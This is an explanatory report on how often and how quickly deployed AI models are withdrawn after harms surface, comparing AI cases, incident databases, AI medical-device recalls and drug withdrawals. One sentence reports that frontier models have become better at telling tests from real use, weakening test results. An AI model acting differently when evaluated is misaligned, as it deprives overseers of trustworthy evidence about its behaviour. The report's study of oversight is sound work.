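# How often deployed AI models are withdrawn after harms surface

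## What withdrawing an AI model means and why it is counted as a safeguard

A deployed AI model is one that people outside its developer can use, through a chat application, inside another company's product or as a download. Withdrawing it means ending that access, permanently or until the fault is fixed, because the model has caused harm or looks likely to. Developers and policymakers often count the ability to do this, called revocability, as a safeguard. Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may ask providers to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so developers must pair testing with monitoring and the ability to "pause or roll back when needed".

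A developer that can switch a model off may still leave it on, or may act only after most of the damage is done. How often and how quickly developers withdraw models is an empirical question, but advocates of revocability tend to treat it as settled.

### Hosted and open-weight models

Whether anyone can withdraw a model depends on who holds its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and a suitable computer can run the model. The file need not be large. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), gpt-oss-20b takes up 12.8 gibibytes and runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory.

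A hosted model stays on machines that its developer or a cloud partner controls. Users send it requests, and they lose access when the operator stops answering. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run. A stricter definition in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) also requires a full description of the model's architecture and enough code to run the model on any input.

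AI models range from closed to open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists models that people can use only through an application (Midjourney v7), models that other software can call (Claude 4), models that customers can also fine-tune by training them further on their own data (GPT-5), and models that anyone can download (Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1). The developer can cut off access to all of these except those that anyone can download. A developer can also lose this ability against its will. According to *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them, but within a week users had posted them on several websites.

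### From a warning to deletion

A developer that learns of a harm has milder and harsher responses to choose from.

| Response | What the developer does | Who can still use the model |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Tells users about a fault or a dangerous use | Everyone |
| Restriction | Removes a feature, a group of users or a country | Most users, or all users with fewer features |
| Rollback | Replaces the latest version with an earlier one | Everyone, in the older version |
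| Suspension | Ends access until it has dealt with the problem | Nobody for a time, or only a few approved users |
| Permanent withdrawal | Ends access for good | Nobody outside the developer |
| Deletion | Destroys its own copies of the weights | Nobody, unless other copies exist |

A withdrawal can be temporary or permanent, and a government can also impose one. In June 2026, the United States banned worldwide access to Anthropic's Mythos model for some weeks, as *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) describes.

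Under *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, a "withdrawal" stops a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, while a "recall" takes out of service, or disables, a system that deployers already have. Cutting off a model that people already use is therefore closer to a recall under the Act.

Withdrawing a model is different from retiring it. Developers regularly retire old models on a commercial schedule, usually because a newer one replaces them. Users lose access in both cases, and only the developer's reason distinguishes the two, so anyone counting withdrawals needs evidence of that reason. The count also excludes models withheld before release. OpenAI at first held back its language model GPT-2 over fears of malicious use, but this was not a withdrawal because the public did not yet have the model.

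### The case for being able to undo a release

Testing before release misses some harms. A general-purpose model can attempt too many tasks for anyone to test them all, and Anderljung and colleagues point to abilities that appeared abruptly as models grew, though researchers dispute how to interpret that evidence. Users also make models more capable after release by fine-tuning them, connecting them to search engines and other tools, or finding better ways to prompt them. Telling a model to reason step by step, for example, improved its results. Faults can also stay hidden for years. Long after OpenAI deployed GPT-3, a user discovered that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that frontier models have recently become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes a clean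 test result weaker evidence.

If some harms will appear only in use, a release that the developer can undo is safer than an otherwise identical one that it cannot. Hosting a model also leaves the developer free to publish the weights later if all goes well. Once it has published them, it cannot close the model again, which is why Tse and colleagues, who include staff of the open-weight developer Z.AI, call such releases "one-directional".

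Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, put the argument into a model with two periods. Society picks a rate of adoption between 0 and 1 in the first period and picks again in the second. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit *b*. With probability *μ* the technology is harmful, in which case each unit also does damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. Only use brings the harm to light: if the technology is harmful, the chance of a signal in the first period equals the rate of adoption. Full adoption therefore reveals any harm for certain, and society, if it can, then stops. The expected payoff from full adoption is

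*b* − *μd* + *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b*

where *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of the second period relative to the first. The part *b* − *μd* is the gamble of the first period. The rest is the second period's benefit, which society collects only if the technology has turned out harmless. The payoff is positive when *μ* is below (1 + *δ*)*b* / (*d* + *δb*). (Gans's draft has a minus sign in that denominator, which does not follow from the payoff.) If society cannot reverse adoption, it has to live with the damage in the second period as well, and full adoption is best only when *μ* is below *b* / ((1 + *δ*)*d* − *δb*).

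Suppose the damage is four times the benefit and *δ* is 0.9. Full adoption is then the best choice up to a 39 per cent chance of harm if society can reverse it, more than double the 15 per cent limit if it cannot. Above 15 per cent, the best first-period rate of irreversible adoption falls gradually, to about half of full adoption at a 25 per cent chance of harm and to zero at high enough risks.

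Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, had earlier reached a more cautious result, that adoption should be gradual when society learns about the risks over time. In their model society can learn by waiting, whereas in Gans's it learns only through use. The basic version of Gans's model also assumes that full use produces a signal by the end of the first period and that use then stops completely. It therefore leaves out harms that millions of users suffer without anyone tracing them to the AI model, and companies that see the signal and carry on. The 39 per cent figure depends heavily on these assumptions.

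### What the argument supports

OpenAI defends gradual release on similar grounds in *How we think about safety and alignment*, which sets out a principle of "iterative deployment", under which the company releases increasingly capable models and learns from how people use each one. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at the company, objected that the post biases OpenAI towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. His objection also matters for revocability, because a company that believes it can undo a release has less reason to hold one back. If it overrates that ability, it will release models it should have kept.

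OpenAI defended hosted access in a 2024 comment to a US government agency on open model weights. It described disrupting hostile groups that had used its models to help with cyberattacks. The company argued that if the weights had been public, these groups could have run the models on their own hardware without dealing with OpenAI.

Critics of open weights object that a released model cannot be withdrawn. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern, because the risks spread across borders irreversibly and the safeguards are fairly easy to remove. When OpenAI released its own open-weight models, it conceded that attackers could retrain them for harm and that it would have no way "to revoke access". Licence terms are a poor substitute for withdrawal. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites the alleged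 military use of Meta's models despite an explicit ban in the licence, and proposes that only credentialed researchers be allowed to download the riskiest models. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that releasing the weights of a model capable of creating weapons of mass destruction would be irresponsible, whatever the general benefits of openness.

### The reply from open weights

Defenders of open weights mostly accept that nobody can recall them, but they argue that a revocable service lacks other protections, several of which Tse and colleagues list. Outsiders can audit an open-weight model and check the developer's claims about it. Testers can attack it with the same tools a real attacker would use, and some research into how models work internally needs the weights. Organisations can keep sensitive data on their own premises, and defenders against cyberattacks do not have to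 depend on a handful of companies. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* points out that a closed system turns a user's text into an answer by a hidden procedure that may involve more than one model, which makes it hard for scientists to infer anything reliable from the result.

Outside scrutiny matters for withdrawal because a flaw has to be found before anyone can act on it. But it helps more with faults in the model than with misuse, because the developer can't see what people do with the weights once they run them privately, as Tse and colleagues acknowledge.

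Another reply is that an irreversible release adds little danger if equally capable models are already public. OpenAI tested this before releasing gpt-oss-120b by training a copy for biological and cyber misuse, as an attacker might. Its safety advisers concluded that even this copy stayed below the company's "High" capability threshold in both areas. On most of the biological tests, at least one existing open model came close to the copy's performance. This is reasonable evidence about one release, but it comes from testing before release, and the gaps in such testing are the reason for wanting to be able to withdraw a model.

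As a compromise, a developer can release a model in stages and give up control only at the last one. Tse and colleagues give the example of the open-weight model GLM-5.3, which was released first to vetted security partners in controlled settings and then through broader hosted access. The developer released the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete, and it could have stopped the rollout at any point before releasing them.

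Much of this dispute depends on how often and how quickly developers withdraw harmful models, which neither side usually documents. If developers seldom withdraw them, or do so late, hosted models have a smaller safety advantage than the ability to withdraw them would suggest.

### How a developer would take a model back

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gave the first full account of the process, borrowing from the way cybersecurity teams handle incidents. It sorts a developer's options into five classes: blocking or admitting particular users, capping how often people can use the model, removing features, forbidding certain uses, and shutdown. Shutdown can mean taking the model off the market, powering down the machines, destroying the model and its data, or barring its return until independent reviewers approve.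 Developers can combine these options, for instance by cutting off the public while emergency services keep their access.

The process has four stages. In the preparation stage, the developer works out what could go wrong, sets the triggers for action and decides who has authority to act. One suggested trigger is evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. Customers whose services would fail without the model need a fallback, which may be an older model, ordinary software or human staff. O'Brien and colleagues also raise the possibility of sharing the authority to stop a model, as Toyota did with a cord that let any worker halt the production line.

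In the monitoring stage that follows, the developer keeps testing the deployed model, scans its inputs and outputs, and collects reports from users, journalists and incident databases. Analysts sort real incidents from false alarms, and they learn to ignore alerts when too many are false. In the execution stage, the developer alerts the authorities, judges the severity, contains the problem and then looks for its cause. Containment can fail even when the switch works, because closing a user's account does not bring back a pathogen design that the user has already circulated. Recovery covers repair, outside checks before any relaunch, and a review of why the danger went unnoticed in the earlier stages.

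An invented scenario in the paper illustrates how quickly a model might be withdrawn. Between one and two in the morning, about 15 per cent of a model's answers stop matching the questions. An automatic limit cuts off nearly all users, analysts work out by five o'clock that the system has been hacked, and the team leader orders an emergency shutdown while the chief executive is asleep. This failure is easy to detect because customers can see at once that the answers are wrong. Staff on duty overnight would not notice harm that builds up slowly or that users do not connect with the model.

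O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that shutting down a model breaks the products that customers have built on it, costs revenue and may let a less careful competitor take the market. Their two real examples are Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which the company pulled after 16 hours, and Meta's science model Galactica, which lasted three days. Neither had been available long enough for other businesses to depend on it, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that companies may become less willing to act as dependence grows. They also exclude open-weight models, for which such measures are "largely unenforceable".

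In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023), the same three researchers and three colleagues examined the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made in July 2023. They listed monitoring and incident response after deployment among the gaps. They also argued that no developer should rely on a single layer of defence, and revocability is one such layer.

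### The chain from harm to withdrawal

Several steps separate the first injury from the end of access. First, someone has to notice the harm and find a signal, which is evidence linking the harm to the model strongly enough to justify an investigation. The time it takes for a signal to emerge is the detection delay. The developer, or an authority with power over it, then has to decide to withdraw the model, and the time this takes is the decision delay. The time needed to carry out the decision is the execution delay. Finally, the withdrawal has to reach the copies in use. The share of copies it removes or repairs is the recall completeness, which can approach 100 per cent for a hosted model but may be close to zero for an open-weight model.

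Exposure, meaning how many people use the model and for how long, grows during all three delays. A harmful medicine goes through the same steps, so the record of drug withdrawals is a useful comparison.

Being able to withdraw a model protects people only if every step in this chain happens before most of the harm does. The amount of harm a withdrawal can prevent depends on the total delay and on how fast use grows in the meantime. If nobody notices a fault for a year, switching the model off instantly cannot undo the harm from that year.

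## How many deployed AI models have been withdrawn after harm

No public register lists the AI systems that their developers have withdrawn, so any count has to start from individual cases. The table below covers fourteen of the best-known cases from 2016 to 2026. In each, people outside the developer could use the system, someone publicly reported a harm or a serious risk, and the response is known. The table includes partial responses, such as removing a feature or leaving one country, because complete shutdowns alone would make a very short list. It omits systems that stayed in full use after a complaint, which are probably far more common.

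The delay is the time from the first prominent public report to the response, so it includes the decision and execution delays but not the detection delay.

| System | Harm or risk became public | Response | Days | Who forced it | Did it come back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, a Microsoft chatbot | March 2016 | Microsoft shut it down | Under 1 | Microsoft, after an outcry over racist posts | Briefly, by mistake |
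| Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot | January 2021 | Its developer, Scatter Lab, suspended it | A few | Scatter Lab, after public criticism | Yes, in 2022 |
| Galactica, Meta's science model | November 2022 | Meta closed the public demo | 2 | Meta, after criticism from scientists | No, but the weights stayed online |
| ChatGPT in Italy | 20 March 2023 | OpenAI cut off Italian users | 11 | Italy's data protection authority | Yes, on 28 April 2023 |
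| Tessa, an eating-disorder chatbot | 29 May 2023 | The US charity that ran it took it down | 1 | The charity, after a user's posts | No |
| Gemini's images of people | February 2024 | Google paused the feature | 1–2 | Google, after criticism online | Yes, from August 2024 |
| MyCity, New York City's business chatbot | 29 March 2024 | The city added warnings, then removed it | About 675 | A new mayor, to save money | No |
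| Apple's news summaries | 13 December 2024 | Apple suspended the feature for news apps | 34 | Apple, after a complaint from the BBC | Yes, later in 2025 |
| DeepSeek in Italy | 28 January 2025 | Italy ordered a block | 2 | Italy's data protection authority | The weights stayed available |
| An update to GPT-4o | April 2025 | OpenAI rolled it back | About 3 | OpenAI, after users complained | No |
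| GPT-4o | August 2025 | OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 | About 170 | OpenAI, citing low use | No |
| Gemma in Google's AI Studio | 30 October 2025 | Google removed it from AI Studio | 1–2 | Google, after a US senator's complaint | It stayed available elsewhere |
| Grok's image editing | Around New Year 2026 | xAI restricted the feature; Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok | 7–14 | xAI and several governments | Both countries lifted their blocks |
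| Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | The United States banned access | Unclear | The US government | Yes, some weeks later |

GPT-4o's retirement is a borderline case because OpenAI gave a commercial reason for it but was also facing a lawsuit from the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after using ChatGPT. Excluding it leaves thirteen cases. The delay before the response is known for twelve of them, and in ten it was no more than two weeks.

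Of the thirteen, five were restored and five remained withdrawn. People could still use the other three (DeepSeek, Gemma and Grok) by another route or with fewer features.

Whenever a company acted without a government order, users, journalists or politicians had complained in public first. A typical example is Tessa, the National Eating Disorders Association's chatbot. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) describes how a user posted the chatbot's harmful advice on Instagram. A vice-president of the charity accused the user of lying in a comment, then deleted and retracted it as other users reacted angrily. The charity took the chatbot down about a day after the complaint spread. But this pattern is partly a result of the rule for including cases, since faults that companies find and fix privately can't be counted.

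The short delays need the same caution, because most of the quick cases in the table are stand-alone chatbots or single features of consumer products. Johnson and colleagues found that consumer products were abandoned faster than systems that organisations use to make decisions about people, who may not know that an algorithm is involved. Stand-alone chatbots were also much easier to abandon than software that other processes depend on.

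### MyCity and the 22-month delay

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to help business owners check the city's rules. Reporters from The Markup and THE CITY tested it in early 2024 and found that a business following its answers could break the law, for instance by taking a cut of employees' tips. Other answers suggested that landlords could discriminate against tenants with housing vouchers and that shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids. The bot also got the minimum wage wrong.

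Eric Adams, then the mayor, acknowledged the problems and promised to fix them. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) reported on 2 April that the city had kept the bot running and told visitors not to treat its responses as legal or professional advice. Officials improved some answers and seem to have narrowed the range of questions the bot would accept. The New York City Comptroller (2025) audited the whole MyCity programme, on which the city had spent over $100 million, and still found the bot's information unreliable. The agency in charge disagreed with every recommendation and made no changes.

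New York City shut down the chatbot because of a change of mayor and a budget gap. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that someone on the new mayor Zohran Mamdani's transition team had seen the newsrooms' reporting and suggested cutting the bot as a possible saving. Mamdani called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. He announced the decision on 28 January 2026, and the bot was gone by 4 February. The notice on its page, reproduced in VICE's *NYC's New Mayor Is Killing the City's Faulty, Sketchy Chatbot*, states that the "beta test has ended" and does not mention the illegal advice.

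A researcher who saw only that notice would classify MyCity as a completed trial. Even with the full story, it is debatable whether harm prompted the withdrawal or a budget cut happened to remove a harmful product. The press coverage clearly mattered, but the product was removed only 22 months later, after a change of government.

### Blocks in a single country

Some governments have ended access within their borders. Italy did so with ChatGPT in 2023, after a data breach exposed users' conversations and payment information. According to *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026), the data protection authority ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data, opened an investigation and gave the company 20 days to report what it had done. OpenAI switched off ChatGPT in Italy but maintained that it complied with European data protection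 law. It restored the service after fixing several of the violations, and the authority continued its investigation.

The Italian authority had less leverage over DeepSeek when it issued its order in January 2025. The Chinese company had told the authority that European law did not apply to it, so there was little to negotiate. It had also published the weights of its R1 model, so blocking DeepSeek's own service could not end access to the model.

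A country block only restricts a model, but it can give a regulator leverage when the developer wants to return to that market, as it did with ChatGPT. Both Italian orders rested on data protection law, which already gave the authority the power to act within days. They are therefore weak evidence of how fast a government would act against a harm that no existing regulator covers.

### Whole models or only parts of them

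Six of the fourteen responses ended access to an entire product for all its users. Five of those products were chatbots or demonstrations with a modest following or a narrow purpose: Tay, Lee Luda, Galactica, Tessa and MyCity. The sixth response was the US government's ban on Anthropic's models, which lasted only weeks. With large general-purpose products, companies withdrew only a feature or a version. Google paused one kind of image, Apple stopped providing summaries for one kind of app, and OpenAI replaced a faulty version with an earlier one.

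In none of the fourteen cases did a developer permanently withdraw a widely used general-purpose model and give harm as the reason.

Closing a product does not necessarily retire the model inside it. New York built its MyCity chatbot on Microsoft's Azure AI platform, which other customers kept using after the city shut the chatbot down. Google took Gemma out of AI Studio, a website for developers, but people could still download the model. The same happened with older software. Johnson and colleagues found that when one city cancelled its contract for a predictive policing system, the vendor often kept selling the system to others. One vendor, PredPol, changed its name to Geolitica a month after the Los Angeles police stopped using its product. Another policing company later bought some of Geolitica's intellectual property.

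Partial measures may be the right ones. If only the image generator is faulty, shutting down all of Gemini would take a useful service from millions of people for no benefit. But a record of partial measures gives little evidence of whether a company would switch off its main product if the fault ran through the entire model rather than one feature.

### Public agencies that abandoned their systems

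The longest list of cancellations covers government systems. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) lists 61 automated decision systems that public bodies had paused or cancelled in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Over half were in policing and law. The researchers asked experts in these countries for examples and searched news reports, government documents and websites, mostly during 2020. Their definition includes any technical system that helps or replaces human decision-making, from simple calculations to machine learning.

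Agencies had used only 31 of the 61 systems beyond a pilot. They dropped three during development and nine after a pilot or test. The researchers classed the other 18 as pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, mainly on facial recognition, though some police forces may already have tried the technology through outside suppliers. A count of 61 withdrawals after harm would therefore be almost twice the number of systems that agencies had used beyond a pilot.

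Outside pressure usually preceded the cancellation of a system already in use. Of the 31 such cases, critical media coverage played a part in 17, and a government review or legal challenge led to cancellation in 18, with some overlap. Across all 61 cases, the most common factor was an agency's own doubt about whether the system worked, which appeared in 31, while official concern about privacy, fairness or bias appeared in 13. Agencies seem to have found it easier to abandon a system over doubts about its effectiveness than over concerns about injustice, although a single case could have several causes.

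Redden and colleagues also studied twelve cases in detail, including nine systems that agencies had used and then stopped using. Based on the dates given for each, these projects lasted two to eleven years, with a median of four. The Australian government's automated debt recovery scheme, known as Robodebt, ran from 2016 to 2019, and the Dutch welfare-fraud system SyRI ran from 2014 to 2020. These figures cover the whole life of a project, not just the time after someone noticed harm, so they can't be compared with the days in the table of AI cases. They do suggest that a system embedded in a public service can stay in use for years in circumstances where a chatbot would be withdrawn within days.

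Johnson and colleagues approached the problem from the side of the people objecting. They searched three incident databases, consulted campaigners and researchers, and chose 40 algorithms that critics wanted gone. Owners had abandoned 24 of them by the time of writing and were still using the other 16. For each one, the researchers built a timeline and sorted the events into six phases:

1. discovery of the system or its harms
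2. diagnosis, often by an outside audit
3. dissemination through the press or social media
4. dialogue between critics and the owner
5. a decision to repair, keep or abandon the system
6. "death", when the owner moves to something else

Owners chose to end most of the abandoned systems, and few explained why. Cases decided by courts or regulators took significantly longer, often several years. In Idaho, an algorithm cut people's home-care budgets, and their lawyers spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts to reach a settlement. Publicity could end a system much faster. About two weeks after an Associated Press story, Oregon's human services department dropped a tool that screened reports of child maltreatment, ending four years of work on it.

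In most of the cases where an owner abandoned a system after deployment, nobody reviewed its earlier decisions, so rejected job applicants stayed rejected and closed child-welfare cases stayed closed. British exam boards were an exception. They replaced every algorithm-assigned grade with one based on teachers' assessments.

Johnson and colleagues picked their 40 cases for variety and good documentation, and stopped adding cases when new ones taught them nothing more. They also counted a system as abandoned if even one of its users had dropped it, and they included tools that nobody had yet deployed. Their count of 24 abandoned systems therefore doesn't imply a 60 per cent chance of abandonment. The study was designed to examine how abandonment happens, and it is informative about that. Redden and colleagues list only cancelled systems. Without government registries of the systems in use,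 nobody can say whether their 31 is a large or tiny share.

### What the incident databases count

Incident databases at least include harms that led to no withdrawal. Popchanovska and colleagues made the largest attempt to extract from them how people responded to incidents. They combined 9,705 entries from three collections: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. Each entry rests on a single news article. A language model, GPT-5-mini, read every article and listed the actions taken after the incident. It found none in 2,803 articles. It then labelled the responses in 6,893 of the rest, assigning each article up to five of 32 response types.

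Depending on the database, 19.5 to 25.2 per cent of the labelled entries had at least one label for restricting or withdrawing a system. Labelled entries make up 71 per cent of the total, so this is about 14 to 18 per cent of all entries. Legal or regulatory action was more common, at 33.5 to 44.6 per cent of labelled entries.

The restriction figure greatly overstates how often models were withdrawn. One entry was labelled a restriction because OpenAI had announced that ChatGPT would remind users to take breaks and would answer personal questions differently. Another concerned ChatGPT's false claim that a Norwegian man had murdered two of his children, but the restriction in the article was Apple's suspension of its news summaries. The figure also missed some restrictions. The technology site CNET paused its AI-written articles after finding mistakes in them, but neither of the two entries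 on the affair received the label. Announced plans counted the same as completed actions, and the same incident could appear in more than one database.

Human annotators also found the distinction hard. Two of them independently labelled a sample of 300 entries. They agreed on the label for restricting a system or feature in 36 entries and disagreed about another 23. The 14 to 18 per cent is best treated as a loose upper limit on how often news stories about AI incidents report any restriction. Full withdrawals make up an unknown fraction of those restrictions.

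Official accounts of what happened afterwards are much rarer. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined the 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025. In 2023, the database's editors had begun tagging reports in which a developer or deployer responded to an incident. Only 48 incidents, or 5 per cent, had such a tag, and most of the tagged reports were reactions from victims, campaigners or legislators, or company remarks to journalists. Five were official statements that the responsible companies had volunteered, including Microsoft's post about Tay and Google's about Gemini's images. In them, the companies promised improvement but did not explain what they had learned.

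Incidents are also a poor unit for counting models. The database includes 41 Tesla crashes in the group where a large technology company both built and ran the system and users were harmed. In 9.4 per cent of incidents, neither the developer nor the deployer is known, and four in five of these involve deepfakes. Nobody can withdraw an unidentified model. In other cases, a single model is involved in dozens of incidents, so withdrawing it would address them all, but the rate would look low because only one withdrawal would be counted against dozens of incidents.

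### A worked rate: recalls of AI medical devices

Medical devices are the one area with a proper denominator. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised and a database of recalls, so researchers can match one to the other. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, did this in November 2024. They found that 60 of 950 devices had been recalled at least once, with 182 recall events in total.

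The rate per device is

*p* = 60 / 950 = 0.063, or 6.3 per cent.

Dividing 182 by 950 would give 19 per cent, but that is the average number of recall events per hundred devices and not the share of devices with a recall. To allow for chance, treat each device as an independent draw with the same probability of recall. The standard error is then

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / 950) = 0.0079,

and a 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from 4.8 to 7.9 per cent.

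This interval leaves out the largest source of doubt, which is what counts as a recalled AI device. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) studied nearly the same population up to the end of August 2024 and found 43 recalls among 903 devices, or 4.8 per cent, with an interval of 3.4 to 6.2 per cent by the same method. At the rates Lee and colleagues observed, three more months of follow-up might have added four to eight recalled devices, too few to close the gap of 17. The two teams probably matched devices to recalls differently. Healthcare Brew (2025) reported that the US health department was "not able to confirm" the numbers in the earlier study. Given both counts, a range of roughly 3 to 8 per cent seems fair.

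The FDA had cleared many of the devices only recently, so there had been little time for a recall. Lee and colleagues corrected for this with a survival analysis, which counts each device only for the period it was followed after clearance. They estimated that 96.6 per cent of devices had no recall after one year, 93.5 per cent after three and 91.8 per cent after five. About 8 per cent of devices therefore have a recall within five years, compared with the uncorrected figure of 6.3 per cent.

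In the same figures, the risk of recall was highest in the first year, when 3.4 per cent of devices were recalled. Of the devices not recalled in that year, 3.2 per cent were recalled in the next two, or about 1.6 per cent a year. The rate fell to about 0.9 per cent a year in the fourth and fifth years. Ren and colleagues found a median of 458 days between authorisation and recall, and the middle half of recalled devices were recalled after 263 to 1,092 days. With a delay of 458 days, a language model that its developer replaces within a year or two might be gone before anyone acts on a fault.

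Lee and colleagues estimated that devices without reported clinical testing had 2.8 times the odds of recall of other devices (interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for the type of manufacturer, year of clearance and medical specialty. Ren and colleagues also estimated a higher risk where information about clinical studies was missing, but their interval, 0.84 to 3.52, includes no effect. A higher risk is plausible because less testing before release leaves more faults for users to find.

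Under FDA rules, a manufacturer can recall a product by removing it or by correcting it where it is, for example with a software update, so hospitals may never stop using a recalled product. Of the 182 recalls, 27 concerned physical or biochemical hazards, which have little to do with AI. The share of AI devices that manufacturers removed permanently because the AI caused harm is therefore likely to be well below 8 per cent, but neither study reports it. Lee and colleagues also could not count software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls, so their count omits an unknown number of repaired faults.

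When Lee and colleagues ended their study, 108 of the 182 recalls were still unresolved, and 20 of those had been open for more than three years.

### Why there is no single rate for AI models

Repeating this calculation for chatbots and other general-purpose models would require a list of deployed models, a record of which ones had caused harm and a record of what the developers did next, all of which are missing or badly incomplete.

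Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish lists of the dates on which older models stop working, usually with a recommended replacement. These retirement lists would give a reliable count of models that users can no longer reach. But they do not normally note that a model had caused harm, so a withdrawal after harm would look like any other entry. A rollback, a paused feature or a block in one country might not appear at all. The number of retired models divided by the number released measures how fast a company replaces its products.

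Published cases also miss many quiet repairs. Popchanovska and colleagues note that retraining, engineering fixes and changes to monitoring mostly stay in internal documents, whereas lawsuits and regulators' orders reach the news. A developer can alter a hosted model overnight without changing its name. Published cases therefore understate how often developers act, and some of the most successful responses to harm may not be publicly visible.

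Press attention, by contrast, inflates the share of recorded incidents that end in a shutdown. Richards and colleagues note that reporters favour surprising or controversial incidents, that only a small fraction of reported incidents reach the AI Incident Database, and that nearly all of its sources are in English. Because a shutdown is news, an incident that ends in one is more likely to appear in the database than one where nothing changed.

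An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose AI systems cause 1,000 harmful episodes and developers withdraw the system in 50 of them, a true rate of 5 per cent. If journalists report 80 per cent of the withdrawals but only 10 per cent of the other episodes, a database will hold 40 withdrawals and 95 other cases. The apparent rate is 40 out of 135, or about 30 per cent, which is about six times the true rate. If developers had also quietly fixed the system in another 200 episodes, a quarter of all harms would have led to some corrective action, but the database would not record those fixes. Without knowing how often each kind of case goes unreported, nobody can correct the published figures or even tell whether they are too high or too low.

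## How often medicines are withdrawn and how long it takes

Regulators list the medicines they approve, doctors publish dated reports of side effects, and withdrawals leave a public record, so researchers can calculate how often medicines are withdrawn and how long it takes. Nobody can yet do this for AI models. Medicines also reach the public in a similar way to AI models. A company tests a new drug on a limited number of people, a regulator approves it, and far more people then take it, often for longer than anyone did in the trials.

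*Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues, 2026) covers 498 new medicines that the European Union approved through its central procedure between 2011 and 2023. Before approval, companies had studied ordinary medicines in a median of 1,787 people and orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases, in a median of 333. They had studied about half of all the medicines in fewer than 1,000 people. The overall median fell from about 1,900 in 2011 to below 900 in most years from 2017.

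Trials of this size can't reliably reveal rare harms. If a reaction strikes a fraction *r* of patients, the chance that at least one of *n* participants has it is

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

Among 1,787 participants, a reaction that affects one patient in 1,000 has an 83 per cent chance of appearing at least once. For a reaction that affects one in 10,000, the chance is 16 per cent. If a million people then take the drug, about 100 of them will have the rarer reaction.

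Trials can also be too short. Companies tested ingenol mebutate, a gel for a skin condition, on 1,165 people, none of whom used it for more than three days. The EU approved the gel in 2012, and it left the market in 2020 because of a link to skin cancer. Doctors may also prescribe a drug to people unlike those in the trials. Lasser, Allen and colleagues (2002), in *Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications*, give the example of cisapride, a treatment for night-time acid reflux in adults. Paediatricians prescribed it to infants, 24 of whom reportedly died.

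### From the first report to the first withdrawal

*Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) covers prescription medicines that a company or regulator withdrew in at least one country because of a suspected reaction. Almost all of the 462 were withdrawn between 1953 and 2013. The researchers found them by searching World Health Organization lists, regulators' websites, textbooks and medical databases, and excluded 75 others that companies had dropped for commercial reasons. For each medicine, they looked for the earliest published report of the reaction and the date of the first withdrawal in any country.

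| Median interval in years (middle half of cases) | All 462 products | Launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first published report | 8 (2–20) | 4 (1–10) |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 (1–15) | 3 (0–8) |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 (6–34) | 10 (3–19) |

The first two medians don't add up to the third because the middle drug is a different one in each row.

The first row corresponds roughly to the detection delay, though a drug may be on sale for years before it harms anyone. The second corresponds roughly to the decision delay, but a single published case is often not enough evidence to establish a signal, so some of the six years were used to gather more.

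Drugs launched more recently had their first report sooner, but the time from report to withdrawal did not shorten consistently. Part of the apparent improvement in detection is an artefact, because the data end in 2013 and so cannot include a 20-year delay for a drug launched in 2005. The same cutoff should also have shortened the time from report to withdrawal, which makes the lack of a clear improvement there more convincing. An early first report did not lead to a quicker withdrawal either. From 1985 onwards, however, over 80 per cent of withdrawals came within five years of the first report, compared with just over half for the whole collection.

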